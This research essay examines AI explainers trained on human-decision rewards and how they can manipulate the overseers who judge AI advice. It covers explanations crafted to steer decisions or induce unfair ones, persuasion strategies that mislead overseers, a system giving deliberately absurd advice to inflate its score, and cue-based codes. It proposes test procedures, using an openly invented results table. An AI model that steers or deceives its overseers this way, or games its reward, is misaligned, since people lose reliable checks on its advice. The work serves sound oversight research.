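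People's responses can also change with experience, which most simulators ignore. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024), which models how people combine their own judgement with AI assistance, treats every decision as separate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspected that people in their experiment stopped believing the AI's arguments after too many misleading ones. A simulator that treats decisions as separate would keep predicting that the same arguments persuade people.

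### Explanations built only to produce a decision

An explainer can also exploit a simulator by finding explanations that change people's decisions as predicted but contain nothing true about the advice. Li and Yin (2024) did this deliberately in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, using scores that supposedly showed how much each feature of a case counted towards the AI's recommendation.

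The researchers collected decisions from 272 people on four tasks, such as predicting someone's income or whether a defendant would reoffend. They trained a small neural network to predict these decisions, with 65% to 79% accuracy. For each new case, they chose the decision they wanted the person to make, started from random feature scores, and adjusted the scores until the network predicted that decision. The only restriction was that the scores had to support the AI's recommendation on balance. They set the scores without examining the AI model that the scores were supposed to explain.

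In the benign version, the desired decision came from a statistical method that combines people's independent judgements with the AI's and is usually more accurate than either. Compared with standard explanations, the manipulated scores significantly raised accuracy on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, detecting toxic text, people were already right more than 80% of the time. The adversarial version used the same network to push people to treat groups differently, for instance to predict high incomes for men and low incomes for women. Decisions became significantly less fair on three tasks by at least one of two measures. In both versions, people rated the manipulated explanations as no less transparent or useful than the standard ones.

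Anyone with the simulator can therefore steer overseers in either direction, and a developer can't rely on the overseers to notice. Li and Yin conclude that the interaction data behind such models needs protection. The benign result is just as much of a problem for an explainer trained on reliance, because decisions improved even though the explanations gave no information about how the AI had reached its verdict.

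### Learning directly from recorded decisions

A developer can avoid simulator error by learning only from decisions people actually made. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of past decisions, so the system doesn't experiment on users while it learns. The researchers thought too little was known about how people use AI advice to build a faithful simulator. As an example, they note that explanations had been wrongly assumed to help people calibrate their reliance.

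The system chose among four options for helping people pick the better of two exercise plans for a fictional client. It could show a recommendation with an explanation, show an explanation alone, offer help on request, or show nothing. It didn't write the explanations. Its choice depended on which of 64 possible situations the person was in. Each situation included the type of question, how well the person had done so far, whether they enjoyed effortful thinking, and whether the AI was right.

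The researchers first gave 142 people randomly varied help on 24 questions each. Then they applied Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q of the long-run reward for each action a in each situation s, and revises it after every recorded decision:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, α is the size of the revision and γ is the weight on future rewards. To improve immediate accuracy, Buçinca and colleagues set γ to zero, which reduces the procedure to finding which kind of help had the best record in each situation. To improve people's learning, they set γ to 0.99 and rewarded correct answers that people gave without help on later questions.

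In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, those who got help chosen to improve their accuracy were more accurate than those who always saw a recommendation and explanation. Help chosen to improve learning taught people more than help chosen for accuracy did, but only in the first experiment and only among people who were less inclined to effortful thought.

The researchers acknowledge that the accuracy result has an important limitation because the system had information on whether the AI was right. It tended to show the AI's recommendation when it was right and nothing when it was wrong, which no real system could do reliably. A more realistic design would estimate how likely the AI is to be right. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes an adviser that combines its own confidence with a model of how likely the person is to accept the advice, and can withhold advice when the expected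 result for the team is bad.

An explainer that chooses among four actions can learn from a table of past decisions because each action recurs. Buçinca and colleagues had about 3,400 decisions for 256 combinations of situation and action, an average of about 13 each. An explainer that writes prose almost never produces the same explanation twice, so the table would have no past decisions for a new explanation.

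Developers could train on recorded pairs of explanations, as in LACIE, with human decisions in place of the simulated listener. But with four decisions about each explanation, the comparisons would be unreliable. If readers are right 60% of the time with one explanation and 50% with another, the better one will lead to more correct decisions in only 48% of comparisons, tie in 26% and lose in 26%.

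It may be feasible to collect human decisions during training instead of simulating them. HD-RL scored eight explanations for each of 1,130 texts in each of three passes, or about 27,000 explanations. Collecting one human decision for each wouldn't take many more decisions than the 21,263 used to build the simulator. But the rewards would be very noisy, and every update would have to wait for volunteers. The developer would also need a new set of decisions for each change to the reward, whereas a simulator can easily be reused.

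It is hard to train an explainer to write explanations without a simulator of the overseer's decisions, and new human decisions are most useful for correcting that simulator. If a developer only needs to choose among a few fixed formats, recorded decisions are enough, and a simulator adds a source of error for little benefit.

### Which methods reward both components

The table compares what each of these methods rewards. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025), one of the methods included, trains a language model to write explanations that let a reader infer the decision being explained. Its reward favours explanations that make the decision clear, whether or not a person would be right to accept it.

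| Work | Source of responses in training | What earns the reward | Rewards both components? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | Simulator fitted to people | A right decision | Undefined, since people saw no advice |
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Language model | Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones | Yes, without correcting for how common each is |
| Band and colleagues | Language model | High probability on the right answer | No |
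| Li and Yin | Simulator fitted to people | A decision chosen in advance | Only indirectly, through accuracy |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Recorded human decisions | A right decision, now or later | Only indirectly, through accuracy |
| *The Value of AI Advice* | Model of human acceptance | A low expected loss for the team | Only indirectly, through total harm |
| *Translate Policy to Language* | Language model | A reader inferring the decision | No |

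Shu and colleagues also mention ComplLLM, a 2026 method by Guo and colleagues that trains a language model to find information that adds to an existing recommendation. The training target is the value of the resulting decision, which again combines the two components into one total.

LACIE comes closest to rewarding both, but its ranking would not remove the incentive for blanket deference if the adviser were usually right. To see why, give its two good outcomes a value of 1, rejecting a right answer a value of m, and accepting a wrong answer a value of 0. Raising acceptance equally for right and wrong answers then changes the average value at a rate of

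$$q(1-m) - (1-q)$$

where q is now the share of all answers that are right. In the human test, the original model was right on 37 of 79 answers, so q was 0.47 and the rate is negative for any m. The speaker had a reason to sound less sure across the board. With q at 0.79, as in the hotel-review disagreements, the rate is positive unless m is above about 0.74, and the same ranking would favour sounding more convincing.

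Direct preference optimisation uses only the order of the outcomes, so a developer has no m to adjust but can still choose the pairs. If each pair contains two explanations of the same advice, the explainer learns to persuade from pairs about right advice and to prompt doubt from pairs about wrong advice. Using equal numbers of each would cancel the benefit of a style that makes all advice more convincing.

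## How an explainer can score well on both components without being understood, and how to test for it

Training on equal numbers of explanations of right and wrong advice cancels the benefit of a style that makes all advice more convincing. But an explainer can still gain by changing its style from case to case. For example, it could write "this review is certainly fake" when the advice is right and "this review may be fake" when the advice is wrong. An overseer who accepts every "certainly" and rejects every "may" would then score 1 on the correct-acceptance rate (RAIR), the correct-rejection rate (RSR) and the balanced score without learning anything about hotel reviews or needing to read past the first line.

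This is the main limit of rewarding both components. The balanced score gives nothing for deferring equally to all advice, but it gives full marks for deferring to a cue. For an overseer who always follows the cue,

$$\text{balanced score} = s_R - s_W$$

where the two terms are the shares of right and wrong advice that the explainer presents confidently. The score then measures how well the explainer tells right advice from wrong, whatever the overseer's own ability. Even partial cue-following helps a lot. If our usual overseer, with a balanced score of 0.30, followed a perfect cue in half of all disagreements and decided as before in the rest, the score would rise to 0.65.

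### One bit is enough

Economists have a standard model of this situation, in which a sender chooses what to reveal and a receiver then acts. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates it with a prosecutor and a judge. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants correct verdicts, while the prosecutor wants only convictions. The prosecutor decides how to investigate but must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

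Without evidence, the judge acquits everyone, because innocence is more likely than guilt. An investigation that always found the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets the most convictions with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Half of those it implicates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants.

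An explainer that is rewarded when its advice is accepted is in the prosecutor's position, and the overseer is in the judge's. Suppose the overseer is better at the task than the AI, so that the AI is right in only 30% of disagreements. The explainer would sound sure about all the right advice and three sevenths of the wrong advice. The overseer would have an RAIR of 1, an RSR of 0.57 and a balanced score of 0.57, but would decide correctly in 70% of disagreements, the same as if they had rejected all the advice. A high balanced score therefore doesn't even guarantee that the explanations improved decisions.

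*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends the model to an AI that informs a person about several yes-or-no facts at once and whose objective is to get as many "yes" answers as possible. If the facts are independent, the person is no more accurate than someone who knows only how common each "yes" is. If the facts are related, some useful information can get through, but the person's accuracy can never rise by more than half.

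Rewarding both components removes the explainer's incentive to win acceptance for wrong advice. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is best for the sender when the sender's payoff is a convex function of the receiver's belief, which holds if the sender receives a fixed reward for each correct decision. Full disclosure is also best under the balanced reward when the explainer knows whether the advice is right, because an overseer who knows this too will earn the explainer a reward in every disagreement.

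But it doesn't create an incentive to explain. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender can do as well by recommending an action as by sending any other message. When there are only two actions, the recommendation takes one bit, enough for a yes or no. A paragraph of evidence and the single word "reject" earn the same reward if they lead to the same decision. A penalty for length, like the small one Shu and colleagues used, would favour the single word.

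An explainer also has an incentive to mislead when it is uncertain whether the advice is right. Suppose the advice has a 70% chance of being right. The overseer should accept it if accepting wrong advice is as harmful as rejecting right advice. But with the weights from the 340 hotel-review disagreements, the explainer's average reward is 0.88 if the overseer accepts and 1.46 if they reject. The explainer could get a rejection by describing these cases in the same doubtful tone as cases where the advice has only a 20% chance of being right. With 100 cases of the first kind and 70 of the second, slightly under half of the doubtful-sounding advice would be right. A rational overseer would therefore reject all of it, and would make 40 fewer right decisions than if the explainer had kept the two groups apart.

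The model assumes that the receiver knows the sender's rule and that the sender sticks to it. A finished explainer satisfies the second assumption because its behaviour no longer changes. Overseers can learn the rule if they find out how the advice turned out, but in many workplaces they get little feedback.

### Adjectives that carry the verdict

HD-RL, the method by Shu and colleagues, kept verdicts out of its explanations, but the wording could still suggest an answer. One AI-written post contained the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too". As Shu and colleagues point out, an explanation could describe this same phrase as a neatly balanced emotional contrast, which suggests AI, or as informal, emotive language, which suggests a person.

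Readers' decisions matched the wording quite closely. They judged AI-written texts correctly 65.3% of the time when the explanation used words that suggest AI, such as "polished" or "structured", and 37.3% of the time when it used words that suggest a human author, such as "typo" or "awkward".

Shu and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't isolate the causal effect of the explanation. Language models chose the wording after reading the texts, so a text described as "polished" may have looked more artificial to people anyway. Explanations that suggested AI also seem to have been rare. If every explanation belonged to one group or the other, the overall accuracy of 41.2% on AI-written texts means only about one in seven explanations suggested AI. In a separate count, 52.8% of the explanations contained AI-type words, so the two counts must have used different definitions.

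Still, choosing the right vocabulary could explain much of what training achieved. Before statistical adjustment, people who read the trained explainer's hints were right on 63.0% of AI-written texts, slightly below the 65.3% for untrained explanations that happened to suggest AI. The published examples also fit this account. For an AI-written request for help with a college project, the trained explainer pointed to "carefully balanced disclaimers" and smooth sentences, while the three comparison explainers all pointed to signs of emotional vulnerability. For posts by real people, the trained explainer pointed to awkward grammar and imperfect wording.

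Readers could have reached the observed 63.7% accuracy without following the HD-RL explainer's wording very often. The comparison explainer that gave its own verdict was right on 85.7% of texts. If the HD-RL explainer's wording matched the truth equally often, readers could have reached 63.7% by following it on about 38% of texts and guessing on the rest.

However, some readers may have learned from the hints. Someone who finds the odd phrase "employer's radars" in a post may learn that people make such mistakes and language models seldom do. The experiment can't separate learning from following cues, because the explanations combined real quotations with suggestive adjectives.

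Cues can become much stranger when an explainer and its reader adapt to each other. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined a method in which one model selects the important part of an image and a second model classifies the image from that part alone. When the selector could show only one pixel of a handwritten digit, the second model classified 96% of the digits correctly. One pixel shows too little of a digit to identify it that reliably, but the selector had classified the digit itself and encoded its answer in the pixel's position. The second model had learned the code because the researchers trained the two models together.

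HD-RL's overseer simulator couldn't learn a code this way because it stayed fixed while the explainer trained, but human overseers who use the same explainer for months could.

### When a cue is all the overseer needs

A good argument against requiring understanding is that people rightly follow many signals they can't explain, such as smoke alarms. If an explainer's tone reliably shows which advice to accept, overseers who follow it will make good decisions quickly, and it would be odd to make them worse at their job just so that they understand more.

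A cue can also be useful when the explainer's doubts are too weak to justify changing the advice. Suppose an explainer indicates that a verdict has a 60% chance of being right, so that reversing such verdicts would lower accuracy on average. If an overseer who is right 70% of the time has independently reached the opposite answer, the chance that the advice is right drops to 39%, and the overseer should reject it. If the explainer had indicated 90%, the chance would be 79%, and the overseer should accept it. The cue improves the decision even though the overseer learns nothing about the review from it.

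The reply fails when the overseer's job is to provide an independent check. A hospital that requires a doctor to approve each AI diagnosis gains little if the doctor approves whatever sounds confident. The reply also fails if the cue stops being reliable. A software update or a new kind of patient could make the explainer sound confident about more of the AI's mistakes, and overseers who never learned to check the advice would have no way to notice.

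Some experiments suggest that confidence cues affect people more than explanations do. In a study of about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explaining the AI's uncertainty, explaining its verdict and giving no explanation. The AI's certainty had a small effect on people's confidence in their decisions (about 5.9 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale), but the type of explanation had no detectable effect.

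People may also rely on cues instead of checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people used a language model that showed its uncertainty at different levels of detail. Showing it for individual words or word fragments increased agreement with the AI, which the paper interprets as more acceptance without better error detection. Showing it for relations within the answer reduced web searches and clicks on links, and people said they relied more on the AI. An overseer who stops searching because the AI has marked its doubtful claims will miss any mistakes it left unmarked.

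### Mistakes the explainer does not recognise

An explainer has to recognise wrong advice to give a reliable cue. But if it can do that on a question with two options, the developer could use the same ability to correct the advice before anyone sees it.

In the earlier example of 1,000 hotel reviews, the AI makes 100 mistakes. In 70 of them it contradicts an overseer's right first answer, and in 30 it agrees with a wrong one. An explainer detects 50 of the 70 and 20 of the 30, and never misclassifies right advice as wrong. If it only changes its tone, an overseer who follows the tone accepts all 270 right verdicts that contradict a wrong first answer and rejects 50 of the 70 wrong verdicts that contradict a right one. The RAIR is 1, the RSR is 0.71 and the balanced score is 0.71. Assuming overseers always keep an answer they share with the AI, 95% of final decisions are right.

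If the developer instead has the system correct every mistake that the explainer detects, the advice is right on 970 reviews. Every explanation now sounds confident, so an overseer who follows the explainer's tone accepts all the advice. Their RSR and balanced score are both zero, yet 97% of their decisions are right. The earlier balanced score of 0.71 came entirely from mistakes that the system could have corrected by itself.

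Real explainers won't be this reliable, and detecting a wrong answer among five options doesn't reveal the right one. Even so, once the system has corrected the mistakes it detects, it registers no uncertainty about the rest. A change of tone can't help with these, so the overseer needs evidence they can check for themselves.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who had no such evidence. They gave five groups of 25 high-school graduates hard maths and science problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which few could solve. Each person judged eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Participants gave no first answer in most cases, so these figures are concurrent. The rejection rates are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance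 rates.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Sum minus one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 46.7% | 0.08 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 64.6% | 47.8% | 0.12 |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 41.6% | 0.17 |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 44.8% | 0.21 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 0.21 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't support this, because people had the same overall accuracy, 60.4%, with the full reasoning traces. The two kinds of explanation differed mainly in how willing people were to accept answers. It is also unclear whether either kind helped, because the gain of 6.6 points in accuracy over showing the answer alone is only about 1.3 standard errors, with about 200 judgements in each group.

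The two-sided explanations were more useful for catching mistakes. They raised rejection of wrong answers by about six points, while one-sided arguments lowered it by five. Palod and colleagues also found that people considered the reasoning traces and their summaries the least helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer. A trace can evidently change people's decisions without making them feel that they understand the AI.

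The clickable sources that Kim and colleagues tested are more promising evidence, but a source can also be a cue. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier work in which citations increased trust even when they weakly supported the claim. If overseers seldom click during training, an explainer could learn to add impressive citations to all advice it predicts is right, and the citations would then be a cue like the word "certainly".

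### Wrong advice that earns a reward

A system that writes both the advice and the explanation can also raise its balanced score by giving obviously wrong advice. With the weights from the 340 disagreements, a correct rejection scores about 4.9 and a correct acceptance about 1.3. A correct verdict that the overseer already agrees with scores zero.

Our usual overseer earns the system 442 points over 1,000 reviews. Suppose the system switches to absurd advice on 100 of the 630 reviews that both had been getting right, for example by calling a review fake because it contains the word "hotel". If the overseer rejects this advice on 98 of them, the system earns another 476 points. RSR rises from 0.70 to 0.86 and the balanced score from 0.30 to 0.46. But the AI's accuracy drops from 90% to 80%, and the overseer makes two more wrong decisions. Recalculating the weights wouldn't solve the problem,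 because the balanced score itself has gone up.

This can happen without anyone intending it. If the system occasionally gives silly advice on easy cases, training will make such advice more common because it earns a high reward. A system that begins to recognise its own mistakes would also lose reward by correcting them, because the corrected advice would usually match the overseer's first answer and so earn nothing.

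The simplest remedy is for the developer to store a verdict for every case before training, then train the explainer only on how it presents that verdict. If one model normally produces both the verdict and the explanation, a frozen copy should supply the verdicts, since training the model to write better explanations could also change its verdicts. LACIE trained answers and wording together and lacked this protection, since its ranking did not discourage wrong answers that the listener would reject.

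A developer who wants to train both together can penalize the system for wrong advice. The penalty must be at least as large as the reward for a correct rejection, which is 4.9 here but would be 22 if the AI were right 98% of the time. The penalty is the same whether the overseer accepts or rejects the advice, so it doesn't change the explainer's incentive to help the overseer reject wrong advice.

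The penalty must also apply when the overseer and the AI make the same mistake. Otherwise, the AI could avoid it by giving whichever wrong answer the overseer was likely to give.

### Cases that neither rate counts

Shared mistakes, such as the 30 in the 1,000 reviews, remain a problem even if the advice is fixed, because the explainer gets no credit for revealing them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* doesn't solve this problem, because its ideal chooser can pick only the overseer's answer or the AI's. A review that both get wrong therefore counts as lost whatever the explanation says.

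Overseers who depend on the AI may also get worse at the task, and the balanced score wouldn't show it. Suppose our overseer's unaided accuracy drops from 70% to 55% after a year, while RAIR stays at 0.60 and RSR at 0.70. The balanced score stays at 0.30, but final accuracy falls from 84.1% to 77.7%.

The loss can be harder to see if overseers pick up the AI's errors. Suppose an AI misreads sarcasm, and overseers who have read hundreds of its explanations start to misread it too. Their first answers used to be right on 70 of the AI's mistakes, but now they make the same mistake on 40 of those, which leaves only 30 cases for measuring RSR. If RSR stays at 0.70, overseers catch 21 mistakes instead of 49. Final accuracy falls by 2.8 points, and again the balanced score doesn't change.

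The balanced score doesn't reward teaching either. An explainer that raised overseers' unaided accuracy to 85% would do more good than most, but its balanced score would stay at 0.30 if they responded to the remaining disagreements as before. A developer therefore also needs to track final accuracy over all cases, the number of shared mistakes, and overseers' unaided accuracy.

### A test procedure

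One test separates explanations that help people judge advice from those that only signal what to do. Overseers answer each case before seeing the advice, which the developer has fixed in advance. Different groups judge the same cases with different kinds of help. Palod and colleagues gave every participant the same four problems plus four drawn at random. This is a sensible compromise because the shared problems allow a fair comparison between groups, while the random ones keep the result from depending on a few hand-picked problems.

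1. One group sees only the verdict, which gives a baseline for the others.
2. Another group sees the verdict and a one-bit label, "confident" or "not confident". The developer sets the label from the explainer's own estimate of whether the advice is right. If the full explanation doesn't beat this label, its content adds nothing.
3. A third group sees the full explanation, and a fourth sees a paraphrase that keeps the facts but removes expressions of confidence and suggestive adjectives. For the post about a new job, the paraphrase would quote "pumped but pretty nervous too" without calling it balanced or informal.
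4. A fifth group sees explanations swapped between cases. Each comes from another review with the same verdict and the same level of confidence. People who check the explanation will find that its details aren't in the review, while people who follow its tone will behave as usual.
5. In every group, the developer reports RSR separately for wrong advice that the explainer rated as probably right. These should be real mistakes by the AI, collected in advance, and there must be enough of them to estimate a rate.
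6. All participants are new. They haven't supplied data for the simulator or used the explainer before, so they can't have learned a private code.
7. Some participants keep using the explainer for several weeks and then judge fresh cases alone. Comparing them with people who saw only verdicts over the same period shows whether the explanations taught them anything or made them more dependent.

Paraphrasing is the hardest step because facts and tone are often hard to separate. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) suggests a way to check the result. Its method measures how much an explanation helps a reader predict a model's answer, by subtracting the reader's accuracy without the explanation from their accuracy with it. It then groups explanations by whether a reader could get the answer from the explanation alone, averages the effect within each group, and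 gives the two groups equal weight.

For advice, the overseer can already see the answer, so the developer needs to test whether the explanation alone reveals that the answer is right. The developer can show people either the original explanation or the paraphrase, without the review, and ask them to guess whether the answer is right. If people can tell from the originals but not from the paraphrases, the tone probably revealed it.

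Hase and colleagues stress that giving the answer away isn't a fault in itself. They estimate that explanations written by people did so about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) repeats the criticism that frequent leakage can overwhelm their adjustment. If 97% of 1,000 explanations leaked the answer, the 30 that didn't would count as much as the other 970. Comparing originals directly with paraphrases avoids this problem.

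Running the whole test on language models is risky because they can be as poor a substitute for people here as in training. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that explanations often didn't change models' predictions of another model's answers, apparently because the predicting models could solve the task directly. A simulated overseer like this would make a good explanation look useless, and it might not follow the cues that people follow.

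None of these steps measures whether people understand how the AI reached its verdict. To measure this, a developer could add a prediction task like the one in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). In that task, a language model judge sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a related question, first without the explanation and then with it. An overseer could similarly predict what the AI would say about a hotel review if the sentence about the room were missing.

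An overseer can judge an AI's advice well without understanding the AI. Kim and colleagues note that explanations from language models usually offer support for an answer and don't necessarily describe the process that produced it. A fact such as the hotel's closing date can help an overseer reject a wrong verdict even if the AI didn't use that fact to reach it.

### An invented result

The table below gives invented numbers for a test of the explainer from the earlier example, which rates 50 of the 70 mistakes that contradict a right first answer as doubtful and the other 20 as right. Each group supplies 300 independent cases for each of the three rates. A real test would need more, because decisions by the same person are not independent. The balanced score combines the two kinds of mistake in the proportions in which they occur, 50 to 20.

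| Help shown | RAIR | RSR on mistakes the explainer doubts | RSR on mistakes it rates as right | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| One-bit label | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Full explanation | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Neutral paraphrase | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Swapped explanation | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

A developer who compared only the verdict and the full explanation would see the balanced score more than double. But suppose the developer had set five conditions for a pass before the test.

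- The full explanation must beat the one-bit label by at least 0.05. It wins by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09.
- At least half of its gain over the verdict alone must survive the neutral paraphrase. The gain is 0.34, and only 0.06 survives.
- Swapping explanations must remove at least half of the gain. It removes 0.04.
- Overseers must catch at least as many of the mistakes that the explainer rates as right as they do with the verdict alone. Their RSR falls from 0.65 to 0.45, a difference of about five standard errors.
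- After help ends, people who had the explanations must be at least as accurate alone as people who saw only verdicts. In 2,000 unaided decisions by each group, they are right 66% of the time, compared with 70%.

The explainer failed all five. People responded to its confidence, hardly noticed when the explanation belonged to a different review, and got worse at catching the mistakes it didn't detect.

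The explanation still improved decisions. Over the original 1,000 reviews, these rates would give a final accuracy of 91.5% with the full explanation, 91.1% with the one-bit label and 84.1% with the verdict alone. A developer who wanted only that improvement could show the label and save people the reading. It would be better for the system to correct the mistakes that the explainer detects, which would make the advice right 97% of the time. Of the 20 remaining mistakes in which the advice contradicts an overseer's correct first answer, overseers would catch 13 with no explanation and nine with this one. The developer would therefore need to retrain the explainer to point to evidence that people can check.
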